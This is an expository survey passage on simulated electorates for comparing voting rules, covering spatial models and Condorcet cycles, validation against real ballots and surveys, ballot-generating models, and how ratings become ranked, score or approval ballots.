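Charles Plott proved in 1967 that cycles can't occur in a spatial model with radial symmetry. Radial symmetry means that along any line through the centre, voters are spread the same way on both sides. Normal distributions have this symmetry in any number of dimensions, and so does a uniform distribution over a square.

Suppose A is nearer the centre than B. The line midway between them separates A's supporters from B's, and the centre lies on A's side. Every voter on B's side has a mirror image, through the centre, on A's side. A's side also contains a strip of voters whose mirror images are on A's side too, so A has a majority. Since the candidate nearer the centre wins every two-way contest, the results rank the candidates by distance from the centre, and there is no cycle. The same argument works with a quality term if ratings fall with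 squared distance, because the dividing line is still straight. The winner is then the candidate whom a voter at the centre would choose.

If a normal electorate is equally spread in all directions, the candidate nearest the centre also has the highest average rating, whatever function turns distance into ratings. Condorcet-consistent rules then score almost 100% by either standard once the electorate is large enough. The model favours these rules, just as independent uniform ratings favour Borda, so their success in it is weak evidence of how they would do with other electorates.

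### How cycles come back

Small samples break the symmetry. If candidate A is half a unit to the right of the centre of a standard normal electorate and candidate B is one unit to the left, 60% of the whole population prefers A, but A still loses about 4% of the time in a sample of 75 voters. In a sample of 10,000, A practically never loses. A cycle needs at least one such upset, and more candidates mean more contests in which one can happen.

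With 75 voters and four candidates in two dimensions, Darlington needed 9,138,797 elections to collect 50,000 cycles, a rate of one in 183. With ten candidates, ten million elections produced 263,777 cycles, or one in 38. Cycles almost disappeared with ten candidates and 10,000 voters. The rate with independent ratings was far higher, about one in four with only five candidates.

Laslier found the same effects of the numbers of candidates and voters in four dimensions. With five voters, 97% of elections had a Condorcet winner when there were three candidates, but only 46% did when there were 50. With 99 voters and 50 candidates, 91% did.

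Many of these cycles are nearly ties. Darlington took elections with a cycle and moved every voter by small random steps, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each axis, until a Condorcet winner appeared. The median was 14 steps, a typical shift of less than 0.04 in an electorate with a standard deviation of 1. Darlington also lists day-to-day changes of mind as a cause of cycles. A candidate's popularity often shifts between daily polls by more than chance would explain, so a person's vote on election day is one sample from the votes they might have cast that week.

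Perception error also makes cycles more common. Darlington thinks it may be their most common cause in real elections, but admits to having no evidence. Independent errors alone can't cause cycles in a very large electorate, at least if voters' positions are normally distributed and equally spread in all directions. Each position nearer A than B has a mirror image across the line midway between them, and voters at both positions are equally likely to vote against their true preference. If A is nearer the centre, there are more voters at the first position than at the second, so A still wins. But errors bring the result closer to a tie, so a small sample of voters is more likely to reverse it. Errors could therefore explain cycles in a club of 75 people, but are unlikely to explain them in a national election unless large groups of voters make the same mistake.

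Skewed distributions are different, because a larger sample only reproduces the skew. Darlington found noticeably more cycles when positions came from a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on one side, like the distribution of incomes. In one study, Darlington drew symmetric positions for 75 voters and ten candidates and then exponentiated them to create the skew. This changed about one election in 250 from having a Condorcet winner to having a cycle.

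Separate clusters can have the same lasting effect. If a million voters form three equal, tight groups at the positions of R, S and T above, the three-voter cycle returns with margins of a third of the electorate. Such a cycle is far from a tie, and small movements of voters won't end it. Darlington studied both genuine and accidental cycles with samples from a normal distribution, seeing no reason for the two to look different. But a rule's success at resolving near-ties doesn't show that it handles cycles with large margins well.

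### How many dimensions

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) surveys computer-science papers with election experiments. Of the papers that used rankings, 25 placed voters and candidates in a space, usually by drawing both uniformly from a square or cube. Two dimensions were most common, used in 18 papers, followed by one dimension, used in 12. A few papers used as many as 20 dimensions.

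*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) found that spatial elections come to resemble impartial culture as dimensions are added. The formula for distance shows why. If the centre is at zero, the squared distance between a voter at *x* and a candidate at *c* is

|*x*|² − 2*x*·*c* + |*c*|².

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the voter's ranking. The last term, the candidate's squared distance from the centre, is the same for every voter, so it works like a quality term that favours central candidates. The middle term measures how well the voter's views match the candidate's. With many dimensions, it is nearly independent from one candidate to the next.

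A spatial model with many dimensions therefore behaves like a quality term plus independent noise. If voters and candidates come from the same normal distribution, the quality term has half the variance of the noise. If both come from a uniform cube, it has only a fifth of the noise's variance. The cube is closer to impartial culture, but neither model reaches it, and cycles still disappear in both models once there are enough voters.

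### How ratings fall with distance

Rolland and colleagues convert the distance *d* between a voter and a candidate into a rating with either a straight line, max(0, 1 − *d*), or an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(5(2*d* − 1))). The curve is nearly flat close to the voter, drops steeply around a distance of 0.5 and flattens again near zero. The straight line rates every candidate more than 1 unit away at 0, so a voter's distant candidates tie, while the curve still ranks them. If ratings depend only on distance and no candidate is more than 1 unit from any voter, both functions give each voter the same ranking, so any rule based on rankings elects the same winner with either. The choice can still affect the result of range voting and which candidate has the highest total rating.

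The curve that converts distance into a rating affects how a compromise candidate fares against a partisan one. Suppose there are two equal camps, with the compromise candidate halfway between them and the partisan 0.2 from one camp on the line towards the other. With straight-line loss, the two candidates have the same average rating whether the camps are 0.8 or 1.2 apart. With the S-shaped curve, the compromise candidate leads 0.73 to 0.61 when the camps are 0.8 apart. When they are 1.2 apart, the partisan leads 0.48 to 0.27, because the compromise candidate is now too far from both camps for either to rate highly.

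Once the rating includes quality or error, the curve affects rankings as well. A given lead in quality changes more voters' rankings where the curve is flat than where it is steep.

### One cluster or several

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) compares electorates with one peak, two clusters, several clusters and a skew. (In this field, "single-peaked" usually means something else, that the candidates can be ordered so that every voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite.) It measures how far the winner is from the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. In the one-peak electorate, Borda, score voting (also called range voting) and Schulze elected the same candidate, 0.049 from that point. In the two-cluster electorate, plurality, the runoff and Hare all elected a candidate 0.232 away, while the best standard system elected one 0.028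 away.

The two-cluster result depends on details set by hand. One cluster has 55% of the voters and centres on (0.72, 0.58), exactly where one of the five candidates stands. Another candidate stands between the clusters at (0.50, 0.48). With the stated spreads, the candidate in the middle should win their two-way contest by only about 50.8% to 49.2%. If the larger cluster had 57% of the voters, the other candidate would win. A study like this should vary the cluster sizes and the candidates' positions as well as the sample of voters.

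### Where the candidates stand

Darlington, Laslier, and Rolland and colleagues all draw candidates from the same distribution as voters. Drawing candidates from a narrower distribution weakens the advantage of being central. In the high-dimensional normal model, halving the candidates' spread cuts the variance of the quality part from a half to an eighth of the noise variance, which brings the model closer to impartial culture.

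Placing candidates closer together can also hurt a central candidate under plurality. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The middle candidate gets 30% of first choices when the candidates are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but only 5% when they are at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. In both cases the middle candidate is the Condorcet winner, yet Hare would eliminate that candidate first.

Theory can support either a narrow or a wide spread of candidates. In *Replicating Electoral Success* (2024), voters are spread evenly along a line and candidates copy the positions of earlier plurality winners. With two, three or four candidates in each election, their positions converge on the centre. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that when candidates greatly outnumber voters, they spread out to match the voters' positions. Most political elections have far more voters than candidates,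 so this result is weak support for drawing candidates' positions the same way as voters' when modelling them.

### Positions that respond to results

All the models so far end when somebody wins. In *Geometric comparisons of electoral rules under feedback* (Mukherjee, 2026), the result affects the next election. In the basic version, each voter moves part of the way towards the winning policy. The fraction is 5% for a voter who already agrees with the policy and rises with distance, up to 22% for someone at the opposite corner of the square.

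This assumption has a large effect. If every voter moved by the same fraction *η* and there were no random shocks, the gap between any two voters would shrink by *η* whoever won, so the voting rule would have no effect on how much voters disagree. If distant voters move by a larger fraction, an extreme winner can bring people together faster than a moderate one. In Mukherjee's example, two camps start at −1 and 1. A policy at the midpoint moves each camp by 0.3 and leaves a gap of 1.4. A policy at one camp's own position moves the other camp by 0.8 and leaves a gap of 1.2. Mukherjee also tests a version with backlash, in which voters move away from a policy that is too distant. Deciding which response is realistic requires evidence about real voters, which the simulations don't supply.

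Candidates can respond too. Mukherjee ran 16 rounds of plurality elections with six candidates and camps of 72 and 168 voters. In one version the candidates stayed put, and in the other they moved towards their supporters and the average voter. In 63 of 64 pairs of runs, the two versions elected the same candidate in every round. But from the second round on, that candidate stood for different policies in the two versions, a difference that a study recording only the winners' names would have missed. Voters ended up further apart when candidates moved in 63 of all 64 pairs.

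With equal camps and random shocks to the voters, moving candidates usually increased the final spread of voters if each voter's support was shared among several candidates, but usually reduced it if each voter supported only the nearest candidate.

*Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (2026) makes ratings depend on earlier results. Its voters care about distance but also favour larger parties, partly to avoid wasting their votes and partly because they follow the crowd. Dissatisfied voters drop the governing party from their ranking.

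Studies with fixed candidates have the advantage of comparing every rule on the same choice, so any difference in the winner comes from the rule. But they measure only how well a rule picks from a given list, and a rule may also influence who stands and what they promise. If plurality draws candidates towards the centre, as in the copying model, a comparison that places them at random omits both this benefit and the resulting squeeze on the middle candidate.

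## Checking artificial voters against real ones

A simulated electorate can combine distance, quality, group loyalty and error in any proportions, and the mix affects which voting rule does best. Comparison with real votes can eliminate some mixes. To test a generating model, a researcher calculates how often each ranking or pattern of ratings should occur under the model, then compares those frequencies with what people reported. Some mismatch always arises by chance, so the researcher checks whether it is larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size.

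Impartial culture is the easiest model to test because it has no parameters to adjust. With 81 voters and three candidates, the expected number of voters for each of the six rankings is 13.5. Condorcet's invented electorate in the first section has 30, 1, 29, 10, 10 and 1. The usual measure of fit, chi-square, squares each gap, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results, which gives 62.9 here. If voters followed impartial culture, the total would average 5 and exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty, so the model would have failed the test if these had been real ballots.

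The same 81 ballots are no evidence against impartial anonymous culture, a model in which every division of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. Testing the model takes many elections. For example, it predicts that in large electorates with three candidates, more than half the voters will share a single ranking in about 19% of elections.

### Why the spatial model fits rankings

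*Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2012) compares twelve models with three-candidate rankings from elections and surveys, to find one realistic enough to estimate how often events such as cycles occur in real elections. The data gave little support to the models in common use, and a spatial model described the data much better than the rest.

Their spatial model places the three candidates on a plane, where the voters follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. For each pair of candidates, a line separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The three lines meet at the point equally far from all three candidates and cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The predicted share of a ranking is the share of voters in its wedge.

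Tideman points out in *Some Research Problems in Computational Social Choice* that this model could have failed. The six shares add up to 1, so five of them can vary freely, but the model has only four free parameters. Three points on a plane have six coordinates, but two kinds of movement leave every share unchanged: rotating the candidates around the voters' centre, and moving all three the same distance towards or away from the point where the lines meet. The model therefore cannot produce some results. For example, if a third of voters rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, no placement of the candidates will fit, because a symmetric electorate has no cycles.

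The spatial model naturally fits each election more closely than impartial culture does, because it has four adjustable numbers and impartial culture has none. The stronger evidence for it is that, according to Tideman, sampling variability explains the remaining deviations entirely or almost entirely. The fit also seems to depend on how many of the voters know the candidates. Tideman concludes that anyone who models the consequences of voting rules should use the spatial model.

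In later simulations, the same two economists set the model's parameters from real voting data. The point where the three lines meet averaged about 0.61 standard deviations from the voters' centre. At that distance, the most lopsided two-way contest possible is 73% to 27%. Under impartial culture, every two-way contest in a large electorate is close to 50–50.

They also found that real ballots vary more than they would if people voted independently, which qualifies the conclusion that sampling explains the misfit. They therefore added enough variation to make the rankings' shares in even the largest electorate as unpredictable as in a sample of 331 independent voters. For example, if a ranking has an expected share of one sixth, its actual share among 10,000 independent voters has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The added variation raises this to 2.1 points.

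This addition keeps cycles from vanishing in large three-candidate elections. Their rate settles at about 0.085%, or one election in 1,200, compared with 8.8% under impartial culture, so the choice between the two models changes the estimated frequency by a factor of about a hundred.

### What the fit leaves open

Three candidates always lie on a plane, however many issues divide them, and a normal distribution in many dimensions is still normal when projected onto that plane. A good fit to three-candidate rankings therefore doesn't show that politics has two dimensions. Four candidates would be a harder test, but the calculation requires integrating over wedges in three dimensions, and the two economists had no algorithm for it when they published their simulations. Tideman lists elections with four or more candidates among the open questions.

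The fit also can't show that quality is unimportant. Suppose ratings fall with the square of distance and candidate A has a lead in quality. The lead shifts the boundaries between A and B and between A and C without rotating them, and the three boundaries still meet at a single point. Moving all three candidates together by the right amount, with no quality term, gives exactly the same boundaries and so the same share for every ranking. This weakens one of Darlington's reasons for leaving quality out, that real elections favour spatial models. With three candidates, a model with quality fits the rankings as well as a purely spatial one does. With four candidates on a plane, a common shift usually can't reproduce the effect of the quality terms, so the two models can be told apart.

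Rankings also don't show how strongly voters feel, so ranked ballots don't provide a way to choose between the straight line and the S-shaped curve of the previous section, even though the choice can change which candidate has the highest average rating. A study that scores rules by how often they elect the Condorcet winner can rely on evidence from rankings, but one that scores them by total ratings also needs evidence about ratings.

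The two economists use their model because it reproduces the distribution of election results, and they don't claim that it describes how people decide. In 2011, Henry and Mourifié tested the spatial model as a description of voters' behaviour and rejected it.

### Ratings from surveys

Rolland and colleagues checked their simulated ratings against two sets of real data. In Denmark, 972 people in the 2009 European Election Survey rated eight candidates from 0 to 10. In France, 26,633 people took part in an experiment around the 2017 presidential election, and the researchers kept the data on the five best candidates. The researchers drew a histogram of each candidate's ratings, plotted the ratings of each pair of candidates against each other, and compared the shapes with those from their simulations.

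Uniform ratings and the copula version both looked far from the real ratings, because real opinions were much more polarised. In the Danish survey, uniform ratings would put about 88 people on each of the eleven points of the scale, give or take about 9, so a large excess of zeros is easy to see. The copula version can't produce that excess whatever correlations it uses, because it makes each candidate's ratings uniform by definition.

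Comparing histograms by eye works for ruling out a model that is badly wrong. It is much weaker for choosing between the beta version and a spatial model, because both can produce lopsided histograms. Rolland and colleagues did not try to fit their models to the data, and they warn that nobody knows whether these two data sets are typical. Their preference for spatial models is therefore less well supported than the corresponding result for rankings.

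The plots of candidate pairs can reveal mismatches that the histograms miss. In the spatial example that Rolland and colleagues plot, no voter is far from both candidates, so nobody strongly dislikes both. A survey in which many people give both rivals a zero would count against that version of the model, even if each candidate's histogram matched the simulated one.

Many researchers use survey answers directly as ratings, without a model. The usual source is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate politicians from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In 1991, Merrill and Tideman built 96 artificial elections from the thermometer scores that Americans gave presidential candidates between 1972 and 1984. Green-Armytage and colleagues drew many three-candidate elections from two surveys, one of them the German Politbarometer, and compared the results with those from four mathematical models.

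Survey ratings contain many ties. If people rated eight candidates at random on an eleven-point scale, 97% of them would give at least two candidates the same score. The researcher must break these ties before testing any rule that needs a full ranking, and Tideman lists how best to do so as another open question.

A more basic dispute is whether one person's 70 means the same as another's. If someone gives every candidate 20 points more than a stricter person with the same views would, every total rises by 20 and the winner stays the same. But people may also differ in how much of the scale they use, and that can change the winner. Suppose 60 people rate A at 60 and B at 50, while 40 people rate A at 30 and B at 50. B wins by 5,000 to 4,800. If the researcher stretches each person's ratings to run from 0 to 100, A wins by 6,000 to 4,000. With only two candidates, the majority's choice always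 wins after stretching.

Using the raw scores makes sense if the 40 people really care twice as much, because stretching throws this information away. But they may simply like using more of the scale, and we can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

Green-Armytage and colleagues reply that they are judging rules and don't need to know any real person's true ratings. With survey data, this means creating artificial voters whose true ratings are defined as the reported scores. The reply is reasonable as long as the artificial voters differ in strength of feeling about as much as real ones do. If much of the variation in scores only reflects habits in using the rating scale, the raw scores exaggerate those differences and are likely to make majority-based rules look worse than they are. Running the study on both raw and stretched scores would show whether its conclusion depends on which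 scores are used.

Even perfectly comparable scores might not reveal how ratings depend on policy. In the *directional* model, an alternative to the spatial one, voters like candidates who take a strong stand on their side of an issue. With zero as the neutral point, a voter at *x* rates a candidate at *c* in proportion to *xc*. A voter at 1 then prefers a candidate at 3 to a candidate at 1, whereas in the spatial model the same voter prefers the candidate at 1. But if spatial ratings fall with squared distance, they equal 2*xc* − *x*² − *c*², by the expansion in the previous section. The *x*² term looks like a difference in generosity between voters, and the *c*² term like a difference in quality between candidates. A researcher who allows for unknown generosity and quality can't tell the two models apart. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, found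 that the published tests between the models amounted to arguments over which statistical assumption was right, which existing methods and data could not test.

### Electorates that imitate a real election

Another approach uses the ballots of one real election to generate new electorates that resemble the original. The simplest method, called bootstrapping, is to draw ballots at random from the real ones, putting each back after it is drawn, so every simulated ballot is a copy of one that someone cast.

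*An autocomplete model for elections* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) describes a program that works more like the predictive text on a phone. It counts how often each candidate comes immediately after each other candidate, and how often each comes first or last. It then uses these frequencies to build a new ballot one name at a time. With seven candidates, the program stores 56 frequencies, while there are 13,699 possible ballots if voters may rank as few candidates as they like.

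Suppose five voters cast the ballot A > B, three cast B > C and two name only A. A comes first on seven of the ten ballots. B follows A on five of the seven ballots that include A, and C follows B on three of the eight that include B. The program therefore produces A > B > C with probability 7/10 × 5/7 × 3/8, or about 19%, although no voter cast that ballot. The method's main simplification is that each name after the first depends only on the one before it.

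A plain version could rank the same candidate twice. In the main comparisons, Duchin and Tapp prevent this by allowing the program only to add an unranked candidate or end the ballot. This restriction distorts some of the original frequencies, including how often a ballot ends with each candidate. A version based on maximum entropy preserves all the original frequencies, but it takes too much computation when there are many candidates.

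The test data came from 1,070 Scottish council elections, in which voters rank as many candidates as they like and elect several winners by the *single transferable vote* (STV), a multi-seat relative of Hare. Most of the experiments used the 282 contests with seven candidates. For each contest, Duchin and Tapp trained the program on a random 20% of the ballots and compared its output with the other 80%. They measured *coverage*, the share of the held-out ballots that also appear in the generated electorate, and *novelty*, the share of generated ballots that were absent from the training data. The succession model, which records which candidate follows which, had about the same coverage as bootstrapping, and its novelty was closer than any other method's to that of the held-out ballots.

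They also built two rival models from the same training ballots. The position model uses how often voters rank each candidate in each place, and the head-to-head model uses the share of voters who prefer each candidate to each of the others. The table shows how many different ballots to expect in a sample the size of the held-out set, and how many of those occur only once, for one contest, Pentland Hills in Edinburgh, with 11,315 voters.

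| Source of the ballots | Different ballots | Occurring only once |
|---|---|---|
| Real election | 1,098 | 598 |
| Succession model | 1,180 | 666 |
| Position model | 1,165 | 639 |
| Head-to-head model | 3,538 | 2,369 |
| Bootstrapping | 470 | 21 |
| Impartial culture | 4,204 | 1,502 |

The position model does as well as the succession model on these counts, but it often gets whole ballots wrong. No one in Pentland Hills cast a ballot that ranked a particular Conservative first, a particular Scottish National Party (SNP) candidate second and nobody else. The position model predicted 236 such ballots, the head-to-head model 46 and the succession model 12. The Conservative often came first and the SNP candidate often came second, but voters usually paired each of them with a colleague from the same party, which a table of positions doesn't record.

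Partial ballots make it hard to run rules that need full rankings on real data. Only 11.6% of the Scottish ballots ranked every candidate, so keeping only those would discard most of the electorate. In their later three-candidate simulations, Tideman and Plassmann count a ballot that names only A as half a vote for A > B > C and half for A > C > B. Duchin and Tapp tested whether real ballots allow a better guess. They trained each model only on ballots that ranked at most four of the seven candidates, had it generate complete ballots, and measured how far these were from the complete ballots that people had cast. Only the succession model did better than adding the missing names to short ballots in random order. The test can't show what the people who stopped early would have written, and some of them may have had no further preferences.

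To test whether simulated electorates would choose the same winners as the real ones, Duchin and Tapp trained the models on all the ballots and generated ten new electorates for each contest. In the 125 seven-candidate contests with four seats, even bootstrapping changed the winners about 6% of the time, so no model could be expected to reproduce them every time. The maximum-entropy version did nearly as well as bootstrapping. The ordinary succession model and the position model did much better than picking the four candidates with the most first choices, but the head-to-head model did poorly.

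That last result depends on the rule. STV starts from first choices, which the head-to-head model reproduces poorly. For comparing minimax with Condorcet-Hare, it matters more whether the generated ballots preserve the two-way majorities, and a test based on STV winners doesn't check that. The succession model generates rankings without ratings. It can supply realistic electorates for measuring how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner, but a researcher would need to add and justify ratings before measuring total ratings.

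Language models can also imitate voters. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) used small open-weight models to play voters in lower-house elections in seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan. Each artificial voter received an economic history, a religion, a description of the district and a habitual party, and then chose among parties whose names were hidden. The researchers compared simulated and real results by the order of the parties' seat shares and by which party won the most seats. They also measured how far each party's share of seats differed from its share of votes. They report that the models reproduce some important patterns known from political science. But the prompts included the national vote shares from the previous election, and the program adjusted habitual support towards those shares. Getting the order right is therefore weak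 evidence of realistic voters unless the simulation beats a forecast that repeats the last result. These checks also concern votes and seats, so they don't test whether the voters' ratings of individual candidates are realistic.

### What researchers actually use

Researchers have been slow to act on the evidence. Boehmer and colleagues examined 163 papers with election experiments from three leading artificial-intelligence conferences, nearly all published between 2010 and 2023. Of the 130 that used rankings, 54.6% used impartial culture, and 16.2% used nothing else. Most of the 130 (62.3%) used only synthetic data, while 13.8% used only real data. The most popular real data set was a survey about sushi. More recent papers tend to use several data sources.

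The second most common model, used in 28.5% of the papers, was the *Mallows* model. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it orders differently from a central ranking. Each such pair multiplies the ranking's probability by a number *φ* between 0 and 1. With three candidates and *φ* = 0.5, about 38% of voters hold the central ranking and 5% hold its exact reverse. Boehmer and colleagues warn that the same *φ* produces different levels of disagreement depending on the number of candidates. At *φ* = 0.5, an average voter disagrees with the central ranking on 30% of pairs when there are three candidates, but on only 16% when there are ten. Researchers who keep *φ* fixed while adding candidates therefore also make their voters more alike, and may mistake the effect of one change for that of the other. A rescaled version of the parameter avoids this by holding the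 share of disagreements constant.

Boehmer and colleagues compare models with real elections using a "map of elections". A program matches up the candidates and voters of two elections as closely as possible, then counts the pairs of candidates that the matched voters order differently. It uses these counts to place similar elections close together on a page. The landmarks include an election in which everybody agrees and one in which every ranking is equally common. For researchers who want realistic data of no particular kind, they recommend models that fall between these two landmarks and the spatial elections with two or more dimensions. Examples are the Mallows model, urn models in which voters copy one another only a little, and a spatial model with voters and candidates spread evenly through a five-dimensional cube. They accept impartial culture as a common yardstick because it has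 no settings and so is the same in every study, but they strongly advise using other models alongside it.

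## Turning ratings into sincere ballots

The ratings that a generating model produces don't settle what the ballots will look like. Even a voter with no wish to mislead anyone can fill in several different honest ballots from the same opinions. Suppose a voter rates ten candidates from 0 to 100:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 92 | 88 | 70 | 66 | 62 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

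Ranking is the simplest conversion. With no ties, there is only one sincere ranking, from A down to J. It keeps the order but not the size of the gaps, so the 4-point gap between A and B looks the same as the 32-point gap between F and G.

### Rounding and stretching

If the ballot allows scores from 0 to 5, the program can divide each rating by 20 and round to the nearest whole number. This voter's scores are then 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. B and C get different scores although their ratings are only 4 points apart, while C and D get the same score although their ratings are 18 points apart.

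Many people would also give their favourite the top score and their least-liked candidate the bottom one. The program imitates this with the stretching described in the previous section. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating *r* becomes

(*r* − lowest)/(highest − lowest),

where both extremes are that voter's own. If the program stretches first and then rounds to the 0–5 scale, the scores become 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Three candidates' scores have changed, so a study should state whether it stretched the ratings before rounding.

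Another method scales each voter's ratings to add up to 1. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses this scaling and then applies the same thresholds to everyone, which sorts each voter's candidates into levels. Under this scaling, a voter with ratings of 10, 10 and 0 gives each favourite 0.5, while a voter with ratings of 10, 0 and 0 gives the only favourite 1. Stretching would give each of these favourites 1.

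### Range voting's built-in advantage

Range voting scores 100% by construction if voters copy their true ratings onto their ballots and the best candidate is defined as the one with the highest total rating. That score is useful only for checking the program, since any lower score means there is a bug.

Rescaling every voter's ratings in the same way preserves this advantage. In their mathematical models, Green-Armytage and colleagues set the highest rating that any voter gives any candidate to 1 and the lowest to 0, and place all other ratings in proportion. This changes every candidate's total in the same way, so the order of the totals stays the same. To fill in such a ballot, a real voter would need to know the highest and lowest ratings in the whole electorate.

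Stretching each voter's ratings separately breaks the guarantee, as two voters are enough to show:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, true ratings | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Voter 2, true ratings | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **True total** | **14** | **11** | **5** |
| Voter 1, stretched | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Voter 2, stretched | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Stretched total** | **10** | **15** | **5** |

A has the highest true total, but B wins the count. Voter 2 only slightly prefers B to A, and stretching turns that difference of 2 points into 10. Voter 1 already used the whole scale, so stretching doesn't change Voter 1's ratings.

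Stretching also makes the result depend on candidates who have no chance of winning. Suppose D joins the election and both voters rate D at 0. Voter 2's stretched ratings of A, B and C become 6.7, 10 and 8.3, and A now wins by 16.7 to 15. If the ballots had shown the true ratings, adding D would not have changed the result.

In the elections that Green-Armytage and colleagues built from the German survey, range voting elected the utilitarian winner 100% of the time with the original ratings and 95.5% of the time after each voter's ratings were stretched to fill the scale. Most of range voting's lead over its rivals therefore came from assuming that all voters use the scale in the same way.

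### Where to stop approving

For approval voting, the program has to decide how far down the list each voter approves candidates. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) quotes the political scientist Steven Brams's definition, under which a ballot is sincere if a voter who approves one candidate also approves everyone they like better. As *How long is a piece of string?* (2017) points out, a voter who ranks *m* candidates still has *m* + 1 sincere ballots, one for each possible cut-off. The voter above has eleven, of which nine can affect the result, because approving nobody or everybody makes no difference.

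Three assumptions give this voter quite different ballots:

| Assumption | Cut-off | Candidates approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone above the voter's own average | 54 | A to F |
| Approve everyone above a weighted average, (3 × highest + lowest)/4 | 73.5 | A to C |
| Approve a preset number, from one to five with equal probability | None | A alone, A–B, A–C, A–D or A–E |

Janson and Smith (2024), in *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers*, argue for approving every candidate rated above the plain average. They assume the voter knows nothing about the other voters, so any pair of candidates is equally likely to be within one vote of a tie for first place. Approving F can tip such a contest towards F. The voter would gain 62 − 30 = 32 points if F beat G this way, and lose 34 if F beat A. Summed over all the candidates, these gains and losses equal ten times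 F's rating minus the average, or 10 × (62 − 54) = 80. For G, the sum is 10 × (30 − 54) = −240. If the voter approves both candidates in a pair, the gain and the loss between them cancel. The voter therefore does best to approve everyone above 54.

Janson and Smith present this as the best strategy for an ignorant voter. Weber, in *Approval Voting*, calls the same ballot sincere, because the voter doesn't consider how others intend to vote. Green-Armytage and colleagues also use it, but note that researchers don't agree on what it means to sincerely disapprove of a candidate.

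The weighted average is an invented cut-off for a choosier voter, who approves only candidates in the top quarter of the range between their least-liked candidate and their favourite. It is as sincere as the plain average. With either cut-off, changing the ratings can change the ballot. If D's rating rose from 70 to 85, for example, the choosier voter would approve D too.

The preset number doesn't depend on the ratings. Darlington used it in the 2016 simulations, where a fifth of the voters approved one of the ten candidates, a fifth approved two, and so on up to five. For the voter above, the approval line falls between candidates only 4 points apart on four of the five possible ballots. It never falls at the largest gap, between F and G, because that would take six approvals.

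Janson and Smith's main theorem implies that such short ballots would be rare if voters approved the candidates they rated above their own average. For *m* independent uniform ratings, the probability that exactly *k* are above their average is an *Eulerian number* divided by (*m* − 1)!. It counts the ways to arrange *m* − 1 different numbers in a row so that exactly *k* − 1 of them are followed by a smaller one. With ten candidates, 99.7% of voters would approve between three and seven, and only 0.14% would approve one or two. In Darlington's scheme, 40% approve one or two. The comparison is only rough, because Darlington's ratings came from positions in a space rather than independent uniform draws.

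The model with independent uniform ratings also shows how much the scheme can cost. The efficiency formula for that model still works when voters approve different numbers of candidates, provided that the points are measured from each ballot's own average. With ten candidates and a large electorate, it gives these social utility efficiencies:

| How voters approve | Average number approved | Efficiency |
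|---|---|---|
| Above their own average | 5 | 86.7% |
| Above the weighted average | 3 | 79.5% |
| Exactly three each | 3 | 76.1% |
| One to five, at random | 3 | 72.3% |

The last three lines have the same average number of approvals, so the differences between them come from how the program chooses the cut-off. Fixing the number of approvals at three does better than varying it at random, but worse than varying it with the ratings.

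Approval voting finished far behind minimax in Darlington's simulations. Darlington presumes this is because an approval ballot records so little of what voters think, but also calls the scheme for turning ratings into approval ballots arbitrary and concedes that approval voting might have scored better with another one. Darlington didn't test any alternatives, so the results don't show whether the poor result reflects a weakness of approval voting or of the simulated voters.

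The scheme is partly realistic. *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020) reports that some participants in an experiment approved a fixed number of their favourites, while others approved every candidate with a positive value to them. But this doesn't support assuming that equal shares of voters approve one, two, three, four and five candidates.

One of Darlington's objections to approval voting holds wherever the cut-off falls. A voter who approves both A and B has no say if the contest comes down to those two, even if they clearly prefer one.

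Approval ballots can also give the rule a perfect score by construction. As the mathematics magazine Plus explains, Brams and Richard Potthoff showed that with only two grades, the candidate with the highest total also wins the pairwise comparisons. A voter who gives A and B the same grade affects neither the difference between their totals nor the comparison between them. A program that looks for the Condorcet winner in the approval ballots will therefore always find the approval winner, so it has to use the original ratings.

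### Ballots that leave candidates out

Simulations usually give every voter a complete ranking, although few of the Scottish ballots that Duchin and Tapp studied were complete. Rules treat unranked candidates differently. Under Hare, a ballot drops out of the count once the rule has eliminated every candidate ranked on it. In a pairwise contest, a ballot that ranks only one of the two candidates counts as a vote for that candidate, and a ballot that ranks neither doesn't count.

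Fox and Bruyns (2025) describe three ways to adapt Borda in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. With five candidates, they give 5 points for first place and 1 for last, which elects the same winner as the 4-to-0 scale when ballots are complete.

| Version of Borda | Points from a ballot with A > B > C | Points from a ballot with only A |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
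| Modified | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Averaged | 5, 4, 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

A voter who names only A puts A ahead of every rival by 5 points in the untreated version, 1 in the modified version and 2.5 in the averaged version. Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged version because every ballot is worth 15 points in total.

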